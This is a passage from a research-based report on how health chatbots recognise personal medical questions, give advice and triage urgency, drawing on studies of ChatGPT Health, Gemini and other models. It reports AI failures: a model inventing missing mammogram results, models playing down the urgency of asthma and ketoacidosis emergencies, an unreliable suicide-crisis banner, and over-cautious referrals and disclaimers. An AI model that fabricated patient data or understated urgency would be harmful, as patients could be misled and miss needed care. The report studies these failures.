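Stating an assumption did not solve the problem. In three of the four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no missing facts, perhaps because the agents noticed only the worst gaps. An assumption such as "I'll assume your kidneys are healthy" also limits the answer to one kind of patient, whereas a conditional warning of the kind described earlier, such as "If you have kidney disease, check your dose with a pharmacist", keeps the answer useful for patients with and without kidney disease.

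Human experts don't always ask for missing facts either. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) looked at patients caring for a wound with the help of an assistant. In one example, the assistant could hear the patient but not see the packets in front of them. The experts who wrote model replies asked for clarification in only 4 of 171 cases. In 36 they described the item so that the patient could identify it, and in 5 they gave a condition that the patient could check. This worked because the patient could see the items. A description won't help when patients can't observe the missing fact themselves, such as how well their kidneys work if they take metformin.

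Newer models may ask for missing facts more often. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often to seek needed context than did older models or physicians who wrote their own replies. The company gives no figures for this, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### When the chatbot already has the facts

A chatbot with access to someone's medical history can skip some of the questions. OpenAI announced a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*) and opened it in July to users in the United States, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*). Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes a similar service, in preview for American subscribers. Copilot Health also stores facts such as the user's age and past illnesses in a Health Profile,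 and may take a history of migraines into account when someone asks about a headache.

A chatbot may already have a user's prescription and latest kidney test when the user asks, "What are the side effects of metformin?" Those records make this generally worded question much more likely to be personal, perhaps likely enough for the chatbot to treat it that way. But the user could be a nursing student with diabetes who is studying for an exam, and people often ask on behalf of a parent or child. If a chatbot applied a healthy daughter's kidney results to her father's dose, it could do more harm than if it had no records.

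*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much health records improve a chatbot's answers. The researchers took 2,257 questions from web searches, chatbot templates and patients' calls to their care teams, and paired them with 1,945 real, anonymised records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question three times, once without a record, once with a summary of the patient's details, conditions and medicines, and once with the full clinical notes. The summaries averaged 269 words and the notes nearly 13,000.

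Clinicians rated a subset of 95 for helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. The last two did not differ significantly. An automated rater scored the full notes clearly higher than the summary on the same subset, 0.95 to 0.85, so its scores may reflect personal detail that the clinicians did not find useful. Adding records did not significantly improve the clinicians' ratings for safety or accuracy, which were already high without them.

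Having the matching record helped Gemini answer even generally worded questions, such as "What is the clinical significance of tachycardia?" The record for that question described a woman with persistent tachycardia (a fast heartbeat), weight loss and chronic fatigue, so Gemini could point out that her symptoms might be connected.

The test probably overstates the average benefit, though, for much the same reason as the diagnosis benchmark. The researchers matched each question to a record that plausibly fitted it, so nobody in the test was asking out of curiosity. The raters also knew the patient's history when they judged the general answers.

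Giving the model records also introduced new mistakes. When a patient asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini's answer covered only causes that fitted the conditions in the summary and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor. Clinicians judged this potentially harmful. Another patient asked about mammogram results that were missing from the summary, and the model invented some.

The most common errors involved time, such as treating a discontinued medicine as current. The automated rater found these errors in 2.8% of answers based on summaries and 5.7% of those based on full notes. Software then revised the answers the rater had flagged, which reduced the errors by 98%, but the same rater judged the corrections.

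Access to medical records may also lead a chatbot to skip questions it should still ask. In Su and Cardie's study, models that received relevant Wikipedia passages became even less likely to seek clarification. The study did not test medical records, but if they have the same effect, a chatbot could read a complete list of someone's medicines and never ask how they feel today. Abbasian and colleagues suggest a better approach for future versions of their agent, which would consult the available records first and ask the patient only for what the records lack.

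### What it costs to ask

People often leave out important facts because they don't know those facts matter. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, says that AI answers go wrong when patients omit context. He wants his patients to show him their chats, which would also let him see what they left out.

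A direct question helps only if the user knows the answer. Early kidney disease often has no symptoms, so a user who has it may sincerely answer "no" to "Do you have any kidney problems?" A more useful question might be "Has a doctor tested your kidneys in the past year?", because a user who isn't sure has a good reason to contact a pharmacist or doctor before changing the dose.

Questions can also delay urgent advice. In the first Wayfinding AI study, conversations with the version that asked questions first took between 4 and 16 turns. Someone on metformin who is vomiting and breathing fast can't wait that long and needs emergency advice before any questions. When the first message doesn't describe an emergency, the first question should be about danger signs, even if another question would rule out more diagnoses.

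The two-column design avoids some of the delay because an answer is on the screen from the start. But Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, so we can't tell from their results whether someone busy typing on the left would notice an urgent warning on the right.

Huang and colleagues found that models often obtained more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns instead of asking them all in one message. Each answer can change what is worth asking next. Asking over several turns is slower, but a chatbot can save time by stopping once another question is unlikely to help. In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained models to correct health misinformation under a rule that penalized each further question more than the last. These models needed about 30% fewer turns than models that always asked.

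Each answer a user gives also tells a company something about their health, and Pew's survey found that not everyone is comfortable with that. Connecting a medical record discloses far more than answering one question about kidneys. Microsoft keeps Copilot Health conversations for 18 months by default, although users can delete them sooner, and says it does not use them to train AI or target advertising. It does not store connected records in Copilot Health, but the chatbot reads them during conversations. HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, does not apply to most wellness products sold directly to consumers.

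The clinicians' ratings suggest a simpler option for people who don't want to connect their records. If a summary of about 270 words helps as much as the full notes, a user could type in only their age, conditions and current medicines. With only 95 rated cases, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the full notes. But a freshly typed list is less likely than the records to include a medicine the person stopped taking years ago.

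## How the answer should change when the question is personal

An answer to a general health question only needs to explain the subject. A personal medical question also calls for advice on what to do next, which the chatbot usually has to give without knowing all the facts.

### What a good answer contains

The answer should start with what the known facts suggest, in words no stronger than those facts justify. For example, it could say that diarrhoea in the first week of taking metformin is probably the drug's usual stomach upset but could be an infection. It should then name the missing facts that could change the advice, such as how well the user's kidneys work. A vague caveat like "I can't be certain" doesn't help, because it gives the user nothing to check.

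The chatbot should then tell the user how urgent the problem is, whom to see, and by when. "See a doctor" could mean tonight or at the next annual check-up, and a user who hopes nothing is wrong will be tempted by the later date. If the problem can safely wait, the chatbot should also explain how long.

Symptoms can change after the chat ends, so the answer should also tell the user which changes mean they should act faster. Doctors call this advice *safety-netting*. Specific signs are easier to use than "if it gets worse", which is hard to judge alone at home. For example, most people can tell whether they are keeping water down.

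The chatbot can also list what to tell the clinician, such as the dose, the date of the first tablet and any other medicines. The user has often typed most of this already, so the chatbot only has to put it in order.

If someone describes danger signs, the answer should start with the urgent advice, because a frightened or confused person may not read past the first line. Telephone nurses do much the same, giving very little other advice to patients who need to be seen immediately. A short explanation is still worth adding afterward, since someone who doubts that vomiting justifies an ambulance may call one if they know what the vomiting could mean.

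### Five answers about metformin

These model answers are for a user in Britain and use the NHS, emc and drug label information given earlier. The deadlines are examples, and clinicians would have to set them in a real product.

"How does metformin work?" needs only an explanation:

> Metformin lowers blood sugar by reducing how much glucose the liver makes, helping tissues take glucose out of the blood, and changing how the gut handles it.

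For "What are the side effects of metformin?", the chatbot adds a conditional warning:

> The common side effects of metformin are nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, stomach pain, loss of appetite, a changed sense of taste and low vitamin B12. Stomach problems usually ease after a couple of weeks. Fewer than one user in 10,000 gets lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Anyone taking metformin who is vomiting and breathing fast should call 999.

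"Is diarrhoea common on metformin?" makes a personal concern more likely, so the answer also covers what to do about the symptom and invites the user to give details:

> Yes, metformin causes diarrhoea in at least one person in ten, and about half of the patients taking it in one American trial had diarrhoea. It usually passes within a couple of weeks, and taking the tablets with a meal can help. A pharmacist can advise if it lasts longer. Severe diarrhoea can cause dehydration, so anyone who has it should speak to a doctor the same day. Anyone who is also vomiting and breathing fast should call 999. If you have diarrhoea yourself, when did it start and how bad is it?

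"I started metformin and have diarrhoea" calls for all the parts:

> This is probably the stomach upset that many people get when they start metformin, and it usually passes. I don't know how bad it is, whether you can drink normally or whether you have kidney problems, and any of these could change my advice. If it's mild, ask a pharmacist today whether to take your next tablet, before it's due if you can. If it becomes severe, stop the tablets for now and speak to a doctor the same day. If you can't keep fluids down, call 111 straight away. If you are vomiting and breathing fast, call 999. Have your dose, start date, other medicines and any kidney problems ready. Have you been vomiting?

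For the user who has been vomiting for two days and is breathing fast, the emergency number comes first:

> Call 999 now, and don't take any more metformin. Tell them that you take metformin, have been vomiting for two days and are breathing fast. These can be signs of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which needs hospital treatment.

The answer about new diarrhoea is the longest because the advice depends on many facts the chatbot doesn't have. The emergency answer can be short because almost none of the missing facts would change the advice.

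### A child, and a question at night

Suppose a mother writes that her 12-year-old started metformin last week and has diarrhoea. The likely cause is the same, but the chatbot can only ask about things that she can see, and the person to call is probably whoever looks after the child's diabetes:

> Diarrhoea is common when people start metformin and usually passes, but children can become dehydrated faster than adults. Call her diabetes team today and ask whether she should take her next tablet. If she can't keep drinks down or is passing much less urine than usual, she needs medical help straight away, so call 111 if her team doesn't answer. Call 999 if she is breathing fast or deeply, or is hard to wake. Have ready her weight, dose and the date she started metformin. Is she drinking, and does she seem like herself?

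Now suppose that an adult with new diarrhoea writes at two in the morning. "Speak to a pharmacist today" is no use for several hours, so the chatbot has to sort out what can wait:

> If the diarrhoea is mild and you're drinking normally, this can wait until a pharmacy opens. Keep sipping water. If a tablet is due before then, call 111, which is open all night, and ask whether to take it. Call 111 now if the diarrhoea is severe or you can't keep fluids down. If you are vomiting and breathing fast, call 999 now.

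These numbers work only in Britain. When physicians compared answers for OpenAI, the faults they looked for included failure to adapt to local healthcare.

### What happened to disclaimers

None of these answers includes a disclaimer. "I'm an AI, not a doctor" can correct a user who thinks a clinician is replying, but it doesn't help users judge whether they need care, because it applies equally to someone asking how metformin works and someone who needs an ambulance.

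Disclaimers used to be much more common. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they put each question three times to 17 language models released since 2022. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

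| Year of the models | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers did become less common in these models, but the decline was less steady than it looks. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Rates also varied widely by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 13.7% on emergencies and 0.3% on medicines and their interactions, so even in 2022 its answer to a question about metformin would almost never have included one.

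Sharma and colleagues also tested image-reading models on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of the X-rays and about 26% of the other images, and the average across the four models from 2025 is about 10%.

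The researchers consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous and want one in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. But they deliberately did not count advice to consult a physician as a disclaimer, so a model's score could have fallen because it stopped describing itself as an AI, even if it also started sending more people to doctors.

In a later study, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected. They followed each version with five different questions about treatment. Of the 35,055 answers they collected from 41 models, about 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. A third of the answers were to clinicians, so even if all of those included the advice, more than three quarters of the answers to relatives and patients must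 have included it too.

Flathers and colleagues defined disclaimers differently from Sharma and colleagues and asked only about mental health, one of the two subjects on which Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers most often. The 11% therefore doesn't show that disclaimers are coming back. Seventeen of the 19 cases described conditions serious enough to consider treating, so the advice to see a professional was usually reasonable, and the 85% doesn't show that models give it regardless of the case.

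Advice to see a professional may also be an incomplete referral if it doesn't say which kind of professional to see or how soon. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of replies to people who disclose mental health problems, separately counts referrals to mental health professionals, other healthcare professionals and helplines. These measures show whom the chatbot recommends, but not how soon the person should go.

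### Whether either one changes what people do

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the chatbot's answers had a disclaimer. The disclaimer's effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion was mixed across conversations.

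Accuracy mattered much more. Participants trusted answers the researchers had labelled inaccurate about two points less on a seven-point scale. Even so, 36% of participants thought the inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate, and 27% accepted the inaccurate one about chest pain.

The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because the answers also differed in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order. More importantly, both groups of answers contained advice to seek care. Some of the "disclaimers" included advice to consult a healthcare provider, and the researchers' own example of an answer without a disclaimer ended with advice to see a doctor if the symptoms continued.

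*The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports 378 ratings of advice in an experiment on AI disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5. Participants rated the disclaimers' influence at 3.25 on average, though their ratings varied widely. People often misjudge what has influenced them.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive the same accurate answer with a disclaimer, a specific referral, both or neither, and would separate worried people from curious ones. Researchers could adapt the design of *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, which randomly assigned Dutch adults to imagine using a skin cancer app out of either concern or curiosity, and compared advice from AI alone with advice supervised by a dermatologist. Replacing the dermatologist's supervision with a referral would test whether "see your doctor this week" persuades people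 who need care without alarming the rest. Researchers would still have to follow real patients to find out whether they saw a doctor.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that on legal, medical and financial questions the model should give people information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". The model should also add a short disclaimer, which can state that it is not a professional, recommend qualified help, or do both. Because either counts as a disclaimer, a reply that ended with "I'm not a doctor" would meet the requirement without directing the person to care.

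The examples are stricter than the rule. In one, a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly asks what is wrong. The answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" is unacceptable because it presents a guess as a diagnosis. The approved answer explains that the usual cause is a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists possible reasons such as dehydration and certain medicines, and suggests standing up slowly. It ends by recommending seeing a doctor if the dizziness is "sudden, frequent, or severe" or if the user has a condition that could cause it.

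The answer explains the problem well, but its referral is incomplete. It includes no deadline, no emergency signs and no question about which medicines the user takes, even though it lists medicines as a cause. Its condition for seeing a doctor is also hard to apply. This user suddenly gets dizzy and loses their sight, so they may already meet it.

OpenAI also rejects some replies that rely on disclaimers. When a user says they might kill themselves, an answer beginning "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" counts as a violation, even though it later mentions a suicide helpline. The approved answer first expresses sympathy, then gives phone and text numbers for immediate help.

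These examples come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and new guidance on conversations with teenagers. The list of changes doesn't mention medical advice.

Models don't always follow their written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) found that OpenAI's models followed the *Model Spec* in 72% to 89% of test prompts, with GPT-4o lowest and GPT-5 Thinking highest. But the test had only 596 prompts for 225 rules, fewer than three per rule on average, so the totals are a poor guide to how the models handle medical questions. The physicians' comparison is more relevant. They judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than older models, and less often than physicians who had unlimited time and internet access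 to write their replies. OpenAI ran that comparison itself and published no rates for these faults.

### Separate health areas and the ordinary chat

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it kept health conversations, files and memories in a separate space. Users who started a health conversation in the ordinary chat would get a suggestion to move there, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces a dedicated space for health conversations in ChatGPT*.

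OpenAI reported in July that, among users with access to ChatGPT's health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. People often mentioned health while asking about something else, such as recipes that had to account for an allergy. OpenAI therefore changed ChatGPT so that it can use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

Someone who asks about metformin's side effects while planning dinner can now get an answer that takes their kidney disease into account. This creates a risk for families, because a mother who asks about her son in her usual chat could get an answer based on her own health records. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, explains that the feature is for the user's own records and recommends a separate account or project for anyone else's, but she may not know that.

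The change also reduces privacy. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's settings. The current help page still excludes the synced records themselves, but a setting that users can turn off now controls whether OpenAI can use conversations that refer to them.

Microsoft says Copilot Health does not share its conversations with ordinary Copilot, although new users can choose to have it review their earlier Copilot chats once. In Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*, Dominic King, Microsoft AI's vice president of health, described the separation as a deliberate safety and security measure.

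The separation protects privacy but can keep important facts out of an answer. Suppose a woman tells Copilot Health about her kidney disease and later asks ordinary Copilot whether she can take ibuprofen. Ordinary Copilot will not have that information unless she mentions it again. Even so, Copilot bases its health answers on credible sources and can search American directories for a doctor by specialty and location, according to Tolmachev and colleagues.

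Opening a health area is a fairly good sign that a question is personal, but developers can't assume that questions in the ordinary chat are general, as OpenAI's 70% figure shows. The ordinary chatbot therefore needs to recognise danger signs and refer people to care as well as the health products do, especially since both are open only to people in the United States.

### The dispute over routine referral

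Some doctors and researchers want chatbots to firmly direct people to professionals, and real conversations give that view some support. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated the safety of 400 health conversations with ChatGPT, 100 from each of four countries, and classed 128 as high-risk. In 56 of those, ChatGPT answered beyond its scope without referring the user to a professional, or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. Sixty-one of the 128 contained incorrect or harmful advice. A referral gives a professional the chance to catch such mistakes.

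The 56 conversations are 44% of the high-risk group but only 14% of the whole sample. Some date from the first months of ChatGPT, so current models may do better.

The mental health professionals interviewed in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) generally supported referrals to human care. They considered chatbots too unpredictable for a crisis, and one cited the principle of doing no harm. Lloyd Minor, dean of Stanford's medical school, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Sentinel Colorado, that people should never rely on a chatbot alone for even a small health decision.

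Others object that a referral is useless to someone who can't act on it. "The alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it," Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, said in the same article. He still wants people with chest pain or shortness of breath to skip the chatbot and get help. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the argument, counts nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week from underserved rural areas of the United States. The count shows demand, but not how many of those users had tried to see a doctor or what they did after reading the answer.

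Many users in *Beyond the Single Turn* described generic recommendations to seek help as dismissive or inaccessible. Some referrals can also carry risks. The study mentions media reports of harm after families called for help in a mental health crisis and police responded.

Critics also argue that constant referrals teach people to ignore them. None of the experiments above followed users for long enough to test this, but simple probability shows why a routine referral conveys so little. Suppose a chatbot advises seeing a doctor in some share of its health answers. Then

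chance that a user who gets the advice needs care ≤ share of all users who need care / share of answers with the advice

If 5% of users need prompt care and a chatbot recommends it in 85% of answers, a user who gets the recommendation has at most a 5.9% chance of needing it. That is hardly more than before, so a user who learned to ignore the advice would be sensible. If the chatbot recommends prompt care in only 10% of answers, and recommends it to everyone who needs it, the chance is 50%.

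The second chatbot is better only if it catches nearly everyone who needs care, which is hard to do. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of the true emergencies. A developer who doubts the chatbot's judgement has a reason to make it recommend care more often, even though each recommendation is then a weaker sign that the person needs care.

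Guo and colleagues object to over-cautious answers because of their effect on anxious people, and reject the idea that everyone else's safety justifies this effect. They argue that a chatbot can adapt to each person, reassuring vulnerable users without becoming less careful with the rest. This assumes that the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. People with health anxiety also have heart attacks, and a chatbot could wrongly reassure someone who needs an ambulance but describes every symptom as "probably just my anxiety".

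The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a chatbot can give both information and a referral. It can explain the likely cause, describe what is safe to do at home, and say whom to contact and by when. Referring people without an explanation makes sense only where the explanation is likely to do harm, as when it would distract them from calling for help in an emergency, or where the chatbot is often wrong.

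The referral has to change for people who can't easily get care. Whether someone can see a doctor this week, or pay for one, is part of the patient context because it affects which advice they can follow. A chatbot could ask, "Can you get to a pharmacist or clinic today?" If the answer is no, it can suggest a free nurse line where one exists, explain what to watch for in the meantime, and say which symptoms justify going to an emergency department whatever it costs.

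## Whether chatbots send people to the right care

Recognising a personal medical question helps only if the chatbot then recommends the right level of care and the user acts on the recommendation. Researchers have mostly tested the recommendation, by comparing chatbots' advice on written cases with doctors' judgements. They know much less about what users do after receiving the advice.

### The ChatGPT Health test

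Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency two days after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 30 medical cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results and vital signs. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide which of four levels of care each case needed. Half of the cases had one right level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

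The researchers submitted each of the 60 texts under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. In every prompt, they told ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

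These are the results for the cases with one right level:

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

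Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Their abstract says the most dangerous failures were in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)", but those percentages are the shares it got right, not failure rates.

Over-triage of non-urgent cases was 95% when the text contained only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it included findings. Most people typing at home have only symptoms to report. But it is debatable whether some of these cases were over-triaged. In one, ChatGPT Health sent a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding to a doctor in 31 of 32 responses. The researchers' working diagnosis was "Hemorrhoids vs colorectal concern", and many doctors would want to examine that patient.

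### Where the 52% comes from

All 64 responses to emergencies concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. For ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in none of the 16 responses when it was given symptoms alone, and in five of the 16 when it was also given test results.

In the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. One version included raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which the researchers took as a sign that the patient's breathing could soon fail. ChatGPT Health identified the raised level but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

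A reviewer objected that the paper tested too few emergencies to support its main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health responded correctly all 128 times. Including these responses would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. But the 17% figure also depends on which emergencies the researchers wrote, so it would be a fair estimate for real users only if they had the same mix of emergencies.

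The 960 responses are also weaker evidence than they seem. The same reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's race or gender barely affected the advice, so 16 responses to one case are closer to one test repeated 16 times than to 16 separate tests. This small effect doesn't prove that ChatGPT Health treats all groups equally, because the results are too imprecise to rule out a real difference in its advice to Black and white patients.

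### Reassuring relatives and missing crisis messages

News coverage of the study often reported that ChatGPT Health changed its advice when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). This finding applies only to the borderline cases, where two levels of care were acceptable. The advice differed from the baseline in 32 of 240 responses with this reassurance and in 8 of 240 without it. Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The 11.7 figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same case, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.7 to 36.6.

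Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and almost all of the advice stayed within the acceptable range. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 13% of responses with the reassurance and 18% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. So reassurance from relatives can change the advice in borderline cases, but the test gives no evidence that it makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies.

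The researchers also tested whether a banner linking to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, appeared in seven cases of suicidal thoughts. It appeared in only 41 of 224 responses. In one case, it appeared all 16 times when the text described only symptoms, but never when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

The banner seems to have been unreliable, which is a serious problem for a feature meant for people in danger. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a method in mind and 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and each total comes from a single case. These counts don't really support the claim by Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The researchers told the reviewers that they had found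 no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

### OpenAI's objection and the repeat test

OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model. One of the paper's reviewers had a similar complaint about the prompts. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their cases were complete and well organised, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real people write. But a chatbot can ask a real person for missing information, and the test did not allow follow-up questions.

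Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available where they worked, so they used six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran the basic version of all 60 texts in four formats. In one format, they rewrote each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts.

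| Format | Acceptable advice, all 60 texts | Under-triage, four emergency texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter required | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter required | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The later models were not much better overall than ChatGPT Health, whose answers to the same 60 texts were acceptable 80% of the time. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency texts. The researchers' main finding is that the same six models could miss from 17% to 50% of the emergencies, depending on the format.

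When a patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis without test results, the models' free-text replies included advice to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two language models scored each reply by its main recommendation and often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a miss. A doctor reviewed one of these replies as part of a sample and judged it appropriate and safe.

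Whether the reply is a miss depends on how the patient reads it. A patient who follows all of it and has no ketone meter will go to the emergency department, but one who stops at "get seen today" may book an evening appointment.

The format can also have the opposite effect. In the team's first experiment, which used their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 one-letter answers but in all 25 free-text replies. The team had concluded from such results that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but dropped that claim after the larger test. The results also don't prove that ChatGPT Health was safe. The models gave a new answer in each format, so the researchers can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the scorers read it.

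None of these formats let the patient reply. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) come closer by revealing each case in up to three stages and scoring the advice at every stage. They told 11 models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, that was the main action in only 33.5% of replies, and the models often recommended care too early.

That low figure partly reflects the scoring rule, which assigns one action to each reply. A reply that gives a warning and then asks a question can count as a recommendation to seek care, though it may be the safest reply. But such replies can also go wrong, as an example from Hua and colleagues shows. When asked "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT gave self-care advice, a long list of emergency signs and a list of possible causes before it asked any questions, so a dizzy person might not read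 far enough to see them.

### Twelve models compared

The benchmark *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) tested level of care on many more cases, using the same four levels as the ChatGPT Health test. It combined five public collections, including forum posts and patients' messages. Twenty emergency doctors rated the 667 cases that lacked a usable label, with five doctors rating each case. The doctors disagreed substantially on 217 of them, so about a third of these cases had no agreed right answer to score against.

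The table covers the 527 cases with one clear level. Each model answered once by choosing a letter and once by writing an ordinary reply, from which another language model inferred the level of care. (More exactly, the researchers took five samples of each and used the most common result.)

| Model | Letter: correct | Letter: too urgent | Letter: not urgent enough | Reply: correct | Reply: too urgent | Reply: not urgent enough |
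|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 16.5% | 10.6% | 76.8% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 18.2% | 5.7% | 74.4% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
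| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 71.4% | 2.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 28.8% | 8.2% | 70.0% | 4.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.2% | 26.8% | 17.1% | 66.8% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 13.9% | 27.7% | 65.1% | 4.7% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

Every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more when it wrote a reply than when it chose a letter. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at choosing a letter but only sixth when it wrote a reply, so a model can classify urgency well and still not convey it in a reply. Replies to emergencies often began with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to the emergency department further down. The scorer counted the mild advice, so the rates for written replies have the same weakness as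 the free-reply scores in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test.

The rates are also not estimates for the public, because about half of the 527 cases were emergencies. That share is surely far higher than among people who ask chatbots about symptoms, so more of the cases could be under-triaged. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models in the table, already have successors.

In both formats, GPT-5-mini under-triaged more cases than any of the other seven proprietary models. The Mount Sinai team logged a version of it as the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time of their study. ChatGPT Health's trouble in January may therefore have been partly due to running on a small model.

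### Why fewer missed emergencies mean more false alarms

Triage involves the same kind of trade-off as sorting personal queries from general ones. Some people with chest pain are having a heart attack and many are not, but their messages can look the same. A chatbot that sends more of the real emergencies to emergency care will therefore also send more people who don't need it.

Suppose 1,000 users describe symptoms and 50 of them need emergency care. The figures below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern for a chatbot with good but imperfect judgement.

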